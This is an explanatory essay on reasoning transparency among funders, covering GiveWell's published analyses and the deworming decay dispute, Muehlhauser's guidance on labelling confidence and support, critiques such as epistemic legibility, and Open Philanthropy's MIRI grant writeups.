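# Reasoning transparency as a norm for AI safety funders and organisations

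## What reasoning transparency is and how GiveWell practised it

Reasoning transparency means presenting a conclusion so that readers can tell what supports it, how confident the author is and how much to change their own view. The phrase is common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most useful ways to give money and time. It is also common among funders and research groups that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In guidance for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) summed it up as the question readers have about any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" A report that cites a hundred studies can still leave that question unanswered if it doesn't show which ones the author relied on.

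Funders also use the word "transparency" for disclosing facts, such as who received how much and when, and for financial accountability, which involves audited accounts, tax filings and board minutes that let others check where the money went. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* lists grantmaking guidelines, descriptions of strategy, key statistics, regulatory filings, and evaluation findings with staff reflections, which is fairly typical of a large American foundation. Only the evaluation findings and reflections come close to showing reasoning, and they come after the money has been paid out. A foundation can disclose every grant and keep clean accounts without explaining why it funded one applicant and not another.

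### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities, mostly in global health, that do the most good per dollar, and to recommend them to donors. GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook and Asana co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, started a joint project to look for giving opportunities in a wider range of causes. The project became Open Philanthropy, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Good Ventures remains its main funder, though Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. According to GiveWell (2017), a page last updated in December 2025, Coefficient Giving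 and Good Ventures may cover no more than 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses.

Coefficient Giving is also by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

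Outsiders can get close to such totals themselves. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, from 226 listed grants. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million. The compiler added up public database entries and noted that the total for unpublished grants was unknown. The disclosed facts were enough for a decent estimate of the total, but not for judging whether the 226 grants were good.

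### The path of a grant

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical grant passes through five stages, though some of its funds skip the first.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest | An investigator finds a possible grantee, or occasionally receives an application through an open call, and sends senior staff a short internal writeup | The open call, if there was one |
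| Investigation | The investigator asks about plans, obstacles and budget, usually for one to three months; this takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time | Nothing |
| Conditional approval | The investigator makes the case in a longer internal writeup; approvers discuss it and decide, often within two weeks | Nothing |
| Formal approval | A funding partner such as Good Ventures makes legal checks and pays | An entry in a grants database, usually within a few months of the grant |
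| Follow-up | The investigator asks about progress, commonly every six months, and may open a new investigation for a renewal | A further entry, if the grant is renewed |

The decision is effectively made at conditional approval, since more than 99.5% of the grants that reached that stage were funded. The reasons are therefore in the internal writeup, where a grantmaker argues for the grant to colleagues or donors. Outsiders do not see this writeup or the proposals that failed. Certain senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval, so fewer colleagues examine those grants in advance.

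Coefficient Giving's published grant records have become shorter. From 2012 to mid-2025, its staff wrote a page on most grants that briefly summarised the grantee's work, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The organisation now publishes a database entry instead, which sometimes groups several similar grants. It leaves out a grant only in rare cases, where publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective.

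GiveWell takes its grants through nearly the same stages but differs at the last one. It explains in a guide for potential grantees that, once a grant is final, it publishes the case for the grant along with its main open questions and reservations. It also asks to publish supporting documents, which may include budgets, monitoring reports and conversation notes. The grantee sees everything before publication and can ask GiveWell to make corrections or remove confidential information.

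Since 2021, however, GiveWell has published writeups only of grants that it recommends, so readers can seldom study its reasons for rejecting a grant. Short notes on types of programme that GiveWell stopped investigating fill part of the gap. Major donors are better placed than other outsiders, because GiveWell may send them a summary of an opportunity while it is still investigating.

### Why GiveWell shows its case

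GiveWell asks strangers to donate on its advice, and its published case is a large part of the grounds it can give them for trusting it. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) gave this as the reason near-comprehensive disclosure suited GiveWell, while dropping it as a goal for Open Philanthropy. Donors who find GiveWell's case weak can give elsewhere, whereas a foundation that spends its founders' money doesn't face that pressure. Besides taking staff time, the practice requires GiveWell to look for opportunities whose case rests on information it can publish and others can verify, so a promising project whose merits depend on confidential conversations is a poor fit.

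GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007) gave another reason, which was that the staff could always be wrong, however hard they worked, so they wanted as many people as possible in the conversation. That argument applies to any grantmaker, whoever the money belongs to. It can also be tested, because it implies that outsiders who read the material will sometimes find errors the staff missed.

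*Our Approach to Transparency* promises a page for every grant GiveWell recommends, an in-depth review of each top charity (the few it recommends most strongly), and reports on types of programme, such as vitamin supplements. When staff substantially revise a review, they keep the old version online. Since 2023, pages have included a summary of the key assumptions, the cost-effectiveness estimate and the largest sources of uncertainty. By convention, readers may assume that GiveWell has no further support for a statement without a link or footnote. Muehlhauser's guidance treats the review of one malaria net charity as an extreme that most analysts should not try to match.

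GiveWell publishes cost-effectiveness spreadsheets alongside its written analysis. For each programme, a model combines costs, measured effects and a series of discounts into a single figure for how much good a dollar does, expressed as a multiple of the good it would do as a cash transfer to a poor household. In the years discussed here, GiveWell's bar for funding was ten times cash. Anyone can open a spreadsheet, change an input and see how the multiple changes.

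GiveWell also keeps a public list of its mistakes, with eleven major issues and some thirty smaller ones. These range from "overaggressive and inappropriate marketing" in December 2007 to spreadsheet errors in 2018 that sent extra money to one top charity. For most of 2013, GiveWell failed to disclose a social relationship between members of its staff and staff of a programme it recommended. One issue, unresolved since 2016, is that most of its internal reviews of interventions remain private because nobody spent the time to make them good enough to publish. Although GiveWell doubts that publishing them would have changed any recommendation, it says that writing up research formally and seeking feedback on it has "on occasion changed our conclusions". It gives no examples there, but if that is right, some of the benefit of publishing comes before outsiders read the research.

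### Forty years of constant benefit

The best-documented case of outsiders changing GiveWell's numbers concerns deworming. Mass deworming programmes give schoolchildren cheap drugs against parasitic worms without testing each child for infection. GiveWell's case for these programmes depends mainly on what the children earn as adults, and nearly all the evidence comes from one experiment in Kenya. Researchers surveyed its participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and GiveWell averaged the three rounds into a single effect of 0.109 on the logarithm of income, a gain of roughly 11.5%. GiveWell thought this implausibly large and cut it by 87%, to about 1.4%. Its model then assumed that the gain began eight years after treatment and stayed constant for 40 years.

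In July 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute published an attempt to replicate this calculation. The institute compares charities by their effect on self-reported happiness. The researchers thought the three survey rounds, taken together, implied a benefit that shrank by about 12% a year rather than staying constant. Including that decline in the model cut the lifetime benefit by 60%, from 0.115 to 0.047 in units of log income, and nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities fell below the bar of ten times cash.

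McGuire and colleagues could see the constant line in the spreadsheet but found no explanation for it on GiveWell's website, so they got in touch. GiveWell already knew that the data pointed to a decline, and in conversation it gave two reasons for ignoring this. It held a strong prior belief that the benefit lasts, since deworming should work through better cognition and schooling, and it thought the 87% discount already left room for such doubts. McGuire and colleagues accepted neither reason. They objected most sharply to the use of the discount, arguing that someone who finds a mistake in one part of a calculation should correct that part rather than adjust an unrelated part to keep the total plausible.

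In the comments under the post, Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had given too little weight to a possible decline, but thought 60% was far too much. The critics had started their decline from the average of the three survey rounds, but an effect that falls over time must start above its average. Starting from the first round would double the first-year value, from 0.006 to 0.012. The three estimates were also imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals, so they might be noisy measurements of one constant effect.

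Cohen explained that the 87% discount came from an informal Bayesian update and was never a fixed percentage. Such an update combines a prior belief with new evidence and weights each by its precision, which is one over the variance. In Cohen's example, the prior estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study finds 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The weights are therefore 16 and 1, and the combined estimate is (16 × 0.5 + 1 × 10) / 17, or about 1.1, which is 11% of what the study found. If the study had found 5, the combined estimate would be about 0.8, or 16% of the finding. The discount is smaller when the measured effect is smaller, so applying the full 87% after the effect has already declined discounts it too much. This is a good answer to the objection, but Cohen admitted that it wasn't on GiveWell's website. The site had only a sentence noting that the latest results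 were smaller and more variable than the earlier ones.

Cohen provisionally estimated a cut of 10% to 30%. If GiveWell had made the change in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. In February 2023 McGuire added a note at the top of the original post. He called the higher starting value reasonable and accepted that the drop was less dramatic than the post had claimed.

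The final figure came in April 2023, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. Cohen modelled a constant effect, which gave a lifetime benefit of 0.115, and a declining one, which gave 0.093. Weighting them equally gave 0.104, about 10% below the previous estimate. Cohen called the choice of equal weights "highly subjective". The starting assumption of a constant effect came from a quick look at ten other studies of childhood interventions. Cohen first counted three of them as showing effects that grow over time, and later corrected that to two.

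So the critique's figure fell from 60% to 10%. The critics were right that the model ignored a pattern in its own data and that nobody had defended the choice in public, but they were wrong about how much it mattered, and publication led to corrections on both sides. The effect on money is harder to establish, because the $2 million to $8 million refers to what GiveWell would have done, and there is no record of any grant having moved. GiveWell did take four deworming programmes off its list of top charities, but Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributes this to uncertainty about whether deworming has much impact at all. That doubt long predates the argument over decay, and GiveWell continued to call the programmes highly cost-effective.

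### Paying for criticism

The exchange prompted GiveWell to announce the Change Our Mind contest in September 2022, inviting critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. In December it reported 49 entries. GiveWell gave two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants. It also made a $20,000 grant to the Happier Lives Institute for the critique that had inspired the contest. The prizes and grant totalled just under $120,000.

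Noah Haber won one of the two first prizes for arguing that a funder that ranks programmes by estimated value will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high, and that the more uncertain the evidence, the bigger the likely overestimate. GiveWell acknowledged that it had heard this argument before and had never fully addressed it. The other first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, whose corrections to a water chlorination model seemed likely to change its result by "very roughly 5 to 10%". A GiveWell researcher split the 49 entries into 100 suggestions and tracked each one. GiveWell expected some money to move between programmes as a result, but expected no programme to join or leave its list of recommended charities.

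That could mean that the recommendations were sound, or that a contest about the details of spreadsheets will mostly turn up details, and the contest gives no way to tell which. It did reveal a problem with how GiveWell published its work. Some entrants proposed changes close to what GiveWell was already doing, because the calculation was in another spreadsheet or a parameter had an obscure name. Others criticised the mortality calculation in the malaria net model, which GiveWell had fixed internally months earlier without releasing the new version. GiveWell concluded that transparency means both making information available and making it easy to understand, and that it was doing better at the first.

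### What GiveWell publishes now

Between February and September 2025, GiveWell published 11 reports on programmes or research questions and 50 grant pages, more grant pages than in all of 2024. Researchers must now have a draft of the public page ready when they ask for approval of a grant, so the page is written while it could still affect the decision. There was still a backlog in November 2025, when 22 pages had missed the target of publication within three months and eight of those grants were more than six months old. GiveWell calls the pages "lengthy and complex" and says that non-researchers often cannot follow them. It writes them for outside experts who might check the work, and offers everyone else its blog and, since March 2025, a podcast. GiveWell has also published the results of an anonymous 2025 survey in which people it had dealt with during grant investigations assessed the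 process.

The number of grant pages is set to grow. Coefficient Giving allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, an increase that The Next Web reported as a one-off surge, and GiveWell is due to publish a page on each grant this money funds.

GiveWell is an unusually favourable case, with measurable outcomes, published spreadsheets and critics who had the skill and patience to rebuild a model. AI safety grants seldom have a trial behind them, and often have no spreadsheet either. The deworming episode still suggests three questions to ask about them: whether outsiders could see only the amount, the conclusion too, or also the reasons; what they found when they looked; and whether the funder then moved money elsewhere or only corrected a number.

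## Open Philanthropy's 2017 guidance on writing transparently

Muehlhauser's guidance came out in December 2017, the year after Karnofsky dropped near-comprehensive disclosure as a goal for Open Philanthropy. It therefore covers how to write an analysis, but not which analyses a funder should publish. Muehlhauser took many of his examples, including one of bad practice, from long reports he had written for Open Philanthropy on subjects from insomnia to animal consciousness.

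He argues that a reader deciding how far to update on an analysis needs to know whether the author has presented the evidence fairly, what expertise and conflicts of interest they have, which shortcuts they took, how sure they are of each main claim, and what would change their mind. Scientific papers already provide some of this information through methods sections, open data and preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. But many papers barely indicate how confident their authors are, and some cite an entire book for one claim without a page number.

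### A cheaper version of GiveWell's standard

The malaria net charity in Muehlhauser's extreme case is the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell's review of it has 125 endnotes, and nearly every substantive claim comes with a quotation from a study, a link to a calculation, a summary of an interview or some other indication of its source. The review also describes GiveWell's research process and links to archived copies of most sources. Where GiveWell makes a claim without a source, it still explains the basis for it. For instance, it wrote that some of the charity's money has probably displaced other spending on malaria, given that countries and other funders have some discretion over their budgets, so readers can tell that this is an inference rather than a measurement.

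Muehlhauser thinks this much documentation is probably not worth the effort for most publishers, including Open Philanthropy, though he doesn't quantify the effort or the benefit. He suggests that they mostly label claims instead of documenting them as GiveWell does. A label such as "I skimmed two studies on this" takes seconds to write and tells readers how thoroughly the author checked a claim. Unlike GiveWell's endnotes, it doesn't let readers check the claim themselves, so it helps only those who believe the label.

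### The main recommendations

Muehlhauser recommends that an analysis open with a summary of its main conclusions, each linked to the section that argues for it, so that readers can go straight to the case for any conclusion they doubt. He also recommends showing which considerations matter most. He says his own report on carbohydrates and obesity failed to do this, because readers couldn't tell that randomised trials had influenced him more than anything else. His report on behavioural treatments for insomnia did better, because readers who disagree can see which considerations to dispute. He explained that trials with objective measures of sleep had found small or inconclusive effects, that he knew of no high-quality trial under everyday conditions, and that he distrusted people's own reports of how well they slept.

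Authors should then state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. A word such as "likely" is often enough, but readers interpret such words differently, so a number is sometimes worth the effort. These are some of his examples:

| Form | Example | Why the author chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A word | It "seems likely" that good sleep matters for performance and public safety | The claim was not the subject of the report |
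| A word in the text, a number in a footnote | The list of about 70 reviews is "fairly complete"; the footnote gives 70% confidence that it misses fewer than five of a specified kind | The text stays readable and the claim is still precise |
| Probabilities with a note on how firm they are | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least 1% "with high robustness" | The claim was a key premise of Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk |
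| An interval | A 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years until high-level machine intelligence, described as "unstable and uncertain" | The estimate was the conclusion of the report |
| The output of a statistical model | A 0.70% chance per decade of a solar storm like that of 1859, with a 95% interval from 0.0% to 11.6% | The model produced exact figures |

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By giving two figures for it, the staff showed that they were fairly sure the chance was at least 10% and very sure it was at least 1%, which is more useful than a single number. Precise figures can mislead, though. When Muehlhauser published probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious, he warned that he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated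 if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

His list of kinds of support has seventeen entries, plus combinations of them. It distinguishes a careful reading of studies from a quick skim, and studies the author feels qualified to judge from those the author doesn't. It also includes expert opinion, vague impressions, general intuitions about the world and half-remembered sources. Authors may use any of these as long as they tell the reader. He wrote that one measure of sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees with the standard laboratory test. He guessed that a better measure would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, but said the figure came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

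A short account of the research can do the same for a whole document. One of his examples is a review that took less than an hour and looked only for systematic reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical evidence. In his report on consciousness, he told readers that he had held its four main philosophical assumptions before he began, and that he had since become more convinced of them, which might be due to the arguments or just to confirmation bias.

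The remaining advice is meant to help readers check claims for themselves. Authors should quote the relevant passage and give a page number, publish data and code, keep archived copies of web pages, and publish transcripts or summaries of important interviews. The shared material can be as large as the 800 megabytes of data and code for one Open Philanthropy study of prisons and crime, or as small as a spreadsheet listing 27 candidate case studies. Muehlhauser allows the most exceptions for interviews, because writing them up takes time and many experts will speak frankly only if they stay anonymous. These exceptions are important for AI safety grants because much of the evidence about a small research group is what other researchers think of it.

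### Reasons the author can't give

When an author can share little of the reasoning behind a view, Muehlhauser writes, "it's most transparent to simply say so". One of his examples comes from Open Philanthropy's early writing on AI, in which staff judged that there was no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoided a certain class of problems. In a footnote, they explained that they couldn't easily summarise their reasons, which came from reading and many informal conversations, and they referred readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

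This is better than a confident sentence with no footnote, because a reader who knows that the reasons are missing can give the claim less weight. But the guidance doesn't limit how often an author may do it. A funder could attach the same admission to every grant, so that outsiders would know the reasons were missing, and continue making grants as before.

### A vague grant case, rewritten

The following case for a grant is invented, and so is the group.

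> The Tarn Group does important work on detecting deception in AI models. Experts we trust think highly of its team. We are excited to help it grow with a two-year, $2 million grant.

No reader could show this to be wrong. An author who followed the guidance might write this instead, also invented:

> We recommend $2 million over two years for the Tarn Group, mainly because AI companies might adopt its method for detecting deception in their models. We put the chance at 25% that at least one of the five largest AI developers will publicly report using the method on a released model by 31 December 2028. This is a judgement, and another month of research could easily move it to 10% or 40%. We rely mostly on the group's first paper. One of us read it closely and feels able to judge the experiments but not the statistics. Three outside researchers praised the team, but two of them have worked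 with its director, and none would let us quote them. We have only the director's word that the group can hire four good researchers within a year. Another reason for our recommendation concerns a developer's unpublished plans, which we can't share. If an independent team tries and fails to reproduce the paper's main result, we would lower our 25% estimate to under 5% and would not renew the grant.

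A statistician can now read the paper and check the part the author felt unable to judge. Other researchers know which result to try to reproduce. After 2028, anyone can look for the method in the developers' reports and, if a replication has failed by then, see whether the funder renewed the grant anyway.

Readers can also say how much they disagree. If adoption is the only benefit that counts, spending $2 million for a 25% chance that a method is adopted works out at an expected cost of $8 million per adopted method. A reader who puts the chance at 5% gets $40 million, and the disagreement is then about why the two estimates differ.

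A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the 25% forecast was good, since the method could succeed or fail even if it was. If the funder had given the same figure for forty unrelated grants, about ten should succeed, and only two successes would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Open Philanthropy later scored its staff's forecasts about grants.

Readers must still take much of the case on trust. The funder may have spoken to eight researchers and mentioned only the three who were enthusiastic. Outsiders can't evaluate the secret reason, or tell whether the author really estimated 25% before the decision or added the figure afterwards. The text also doesn't say which other groups could have received the $2 million. The guidance doesn't raise that question because Muehlhauser wrote it for analyses in general, not for grants.

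### Being easy to argue with

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who checks the claims in non-fiction books, reached a similar idea from a critic's perspective. *Epistemic Legibility* (Van Nostrand, 2022) describes "being easy to argue with" as a virtue separate from being correct. A legible work makes it easy to find the claims on which its conclusion depends and to work out how to check them. If it is wrong, somebody can point to the error, often quite simply, whereas an illegible work remains "at an unknown level of correctness".

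She cites *Mindset*, by the psychologist Carol Dweck, as a legible work that she thinks is wrong. Dweck reported the exact words experimenters used to praise children, either for being smart or for working hard, so the blogger Scott Alexander could object that such a tiny difference in wording was unlikely to produce the huge effects Dweck found, with 67% of one group choosing challenging goals and 8% of the other. By contrast, American and international health authorities gave no source when they claimed early in the Covid pandemic that the virus wasn't airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. A researcher later spent dozens or even hundreds of hours tracing the number, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis.

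Reviewers of AI developers' safety claims have drawn the same distinction. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the report's information separately from its analysis. METR found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places.

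Most of Van Nostrand's practical advice matches Muehlhauser's, including on page numbers. She also accepts "gut feeling" as evidence if the author labels it. They differ most over reasons that an author withholds. Muehlhauser considers an author who admits to withholding reasons transparent, since the reader knows how to respond. Van Nostrand accepts "this wasn't aimed at you" as a defence, but adds that it doesn't make the work more legible. If an author wants people to act and those people can't check the argument, she considers that an "extremely valid criticism". By that standard, GiveWell owes outsiders more transparency than Open Philanthropy does.

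She also noticed that writers who explain their reasoning get most of the criticism, which is a bad incentive. She calls this a tax on legibility. Critics tend not to pursue vague arguments, because they would have to guess at every possible reason and answer each one. A funder that publishes ten pages on a grant can expect more complaints than one that publishes a sentence, even if the first funder's grants are better.

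### Objections to the style

In September 2022 a user called Lizka reposted Muehlhauser's guidance on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and called reasoning transparency a key value of effective altruism. Several commenters agreed, but others had doubts.

One commenter saw no point in authors rating their own confidence, and illustrated why with two plausible notes on how far to trust the comment itself. In the first, the commenter claimed several hours of thought and more than a decade of judging arguments online. In the second, the commenter admitted to haste, tiredness and a lack of expertise. Readers couldn't verify either note, and both would make the author look good, because readers might take the first as a sign of knowledge and the second as a sign of honesty.

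The objection works against general notes about the author's state of mind but is weaker against a probability attached to a particular claim. Muehlhauser had already told readers in the guidance not to assume that his predictions were well calibrated, because he gave them to make clear what he was claiming. Another commenter, bruce, illustrated the value of such clarity with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the invasion, President Kennedy and his military chiefs understood "fair chance" differently. A number would have prevented the misunderstanding even if nobody had trusted the estimate.

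The problem of trust has come up again with safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), outsiders find it hard to rely on a developer's argument when its probabilities are subjective and nobody else can reproduce them. The paper proposes adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds, by replacing the experts with language models. Outsiders could then rerun the panel. But they might get the same wrong answer each time, so somebody would still have to compare the estimates with what happened.

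One commenter, a mathematician, found the style comfortable but thought it suited only some subjects. Questions such as what gives life meaning, or whether capitalism is the right framework for society, depend on a whole worldview, and an author who splits a worldview into separate claims with separate probabilities may lose the connections between them. In reply, bruce asked whether readers would be worse off for knowing that a claim about capitalism came from prize-winning research, a survey of 100 people or personal experience. That is a good defence of labelling support, but it doesn't explain how to assign a probability to a worldview. A third commenter, who liked the practice overall, added that it makes writing take more effort and can discourage exploration.

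The commenter who criticised confidence ratings also distrusted citations, arguing that think tanks, governments and charities often present bad arguments with many references because they assume few readers will check them. The commenter preferred that readers ask for sources when they want to dispute something. Van Nostrand admits that she used to search for an article that agreed with her and link to it, although it wasn't the reason for her belief. The guidance discourages this by asking authors to say what support they actually have. When readers have to ask for sources, the answer may reach only the person who asked. McGuire and colleagues got GiveWell's reasons for its deworming assumption by asking, and other readers learned them only because the group published a post.

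The most serious objection had appeared three months earlier, when Kulveit (2022) argued in *Limits to Legibility* that the reasons people give are often not the ones that persuaded them. He compared human reasoning to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It searched through sequences of moves, which anyone can follow, but it evaluated positions with a neural network trained on a huge number of games, and those evaluations are very hard to explain. Skilled people also combine explicit steps with trained intuition. When asked to justify an intuitive conclusion, they may give a respectable argument they never relied on. If a critic refutes it, they either keep the conclusion anyway or, worse, abandon a sound intuition because of a weak argument.

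If the writer in the invented grant case really favoured the Tarn Group because its director was impressive, a failed replication would not reduce the writer's enthusiasm, whatever the text said about renewal. Kulveit thinks that some of the main disagreements about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, are of this kind. He compares a newcomer to the field with a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position, except that the alignment experts can't settle their disagreement by playing each other.

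His remedy is to describe where an intuition came from and how often it has been right. For example, an adviser might say that their doubt about someone's plan comes from meeting a hundred people in similar positions, and that such doubts have proved right more than half the time. This fits the guidance, which lists intuition as a kind of support. Muehlhauser had done something similar in his report on consciousness, where he told readers that he had first produced his probabilities by intuition and only afterwards filled in a table of factors that seemed to explain them.

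In a reply to Kulveit, a forum user called ofer argued that people who make high-stakes decisions may be pursuing status or power without realising it, in which case it is probably good to put their justifications under a lot of pressure. This applies directly to funders, whose unexplained hunches may come from long experience or from liking the applicant. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of how earlier hunches turned out.

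### Who has taken it up

Charities now use the guidance in teaching. *Reasoning Transparency*, by Effective Thesis, a charity that advises students on research topics, includes small-group exercises. The charity has also run a workshop on the skill. Ambitious Impact, which helps people start new charities, recommends Muehlhauser's guidance in a research training guide that was online by late 2025. It adds a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, but admits that its own staff don't always use it. Trainees learn to search a draft for "think" and "maybe" and look for something more concrete. In one exercise, they criticise a text about salt reduction that contains the phrase "there may be a chance".

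Other groups follow similar practices, though they may not have taken them from Muehlhauser. In 2023 the global health team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had worked mostly for Open Philanthropy, described its methods in *Our research process*, hoping to make its research as transparent as possible. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's report, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on evidence the public couldn't see. This is more useful than one general disclaimer because readers can tell which conclusions they can't check.

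The funder now looks for this skill when it hires. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving listed "reasoning transparency" among the qualities it most wanted in research and strategy fellows, who would help launch global health funds of more than $100 million each. In another advert from early 2026, for a job involving communications, it asked for clear arguments "with transparent reasoning" in writing and conversation. The fellows' written recommendations go to senior leadership, so outsiders will see that reasoning only if Coefficient Giving publishes it.

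## Two detailed grant writeups: MIRI in 2016 and OpenAI in 2017

Open Philanthropy explained two of its AI grants at length before Muehlhauser wrote the guidance. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. That was nearly three times the roughly $11 million in AI grants that Karnofsky reported for all of 2016 in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

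### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research

MIRI was hard to judge because it worked outside universities on problems that few academics studied. Karnofsky had criticised it at length in 2012, when he assumed that experts ignored MIRI's warnings about AI because they had good counterarguments. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he no longer believed this, and that the subject had no established field of experts.

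Open Philanthropy therefore organised its own review. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, such as a claim about the trillionth digit of pi. The other was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

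Open Philanthropy had each of the four written papers reviewed by two of its four technical advisers, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, on "logical induction", wasn't written up yet, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, assessed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer.

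Most reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper on self-reference impressed its external reviewer. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving these problems would do much to reduce the risks from AI, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative".

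MIRI had predicted in writing that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy linked to this prediction and admitted that it hadn't found a better method. It had also asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute, so the papers may not have been MIRI's best work.

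Readers could check some of this because Open Philanthropy published anonymised reviews of the three finished papers. But it gave only its conclusions about the agenda's relevance and promised to add its reasons later.

### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Two years at the top figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Staff chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal their view that MIRI had substantial value but didn't deserve full funding.

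The main argument for giving anything was that the assessment might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Few other funders were likely to support such unusual work. Staff also hoped that MIRI would attract more researchers to AI safety, and they wanted to recognise its early writing on alignment. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

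The page is unusually blunt about a grantee. Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and that MIRI's staff had very little experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

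MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far and told supporters that its growth plans still depended on other donors. Those donors could now dispute Open Philanthropy's detailed assessment. One said they gave to MIRI partly because they agreed with the more favourable advisers, and a forum user bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more positive.

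### Dewey's 2017 post

Dewey (2017) gave the promised reasons, as a personal view, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the work Open Philanthropy had reviewed, which aims at a complete, principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions.

Dewey reconstructed MIRI's case in four steps. First, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Second, designers who lack a satisfying account of reasoning will make many mistakes. Third, even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Fourth, designers should therefore work out such an account before they build the system.

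Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to real systems, because he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or fix one. He estimated about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI if it matured and little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

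Dewey preferred the approach of training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and he was about 75% confident in this comparison. If MIRI's work were useless whenever the alternative succeeded, and the two probabilities were independent, the result would be 20% × 25%, or 5%. Because Dewey published his numbers, readers can see that his 10% implies he rejected at least one of those assumptions, though he didn't explain which.

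Another of Dewey's reasons was that few AI researchers supported the work, but he also supplied the best argument against relying on this. He believed that MIRI had made a very significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't explain the limited support from AI researchers the same way, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and sometimes praised them. Karnofsky had learned not to treat missing endorsements as proof that an argument was wrong, so Dewey needed a reason like this to count them against the AI research.

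Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that the reconstruction was decent but changed the step about minor mistakes. He thought small errors early in the design could make a system extremely hard to align later. He expected a careful project to get stuck more often than to cause a disaster. Dewey asked which kinds of failure the research would prevent. MIRI answered that it expected better general understanding to help with many of them, rather than each research problem to correspond to one failure. Dewey promised to think more about it.

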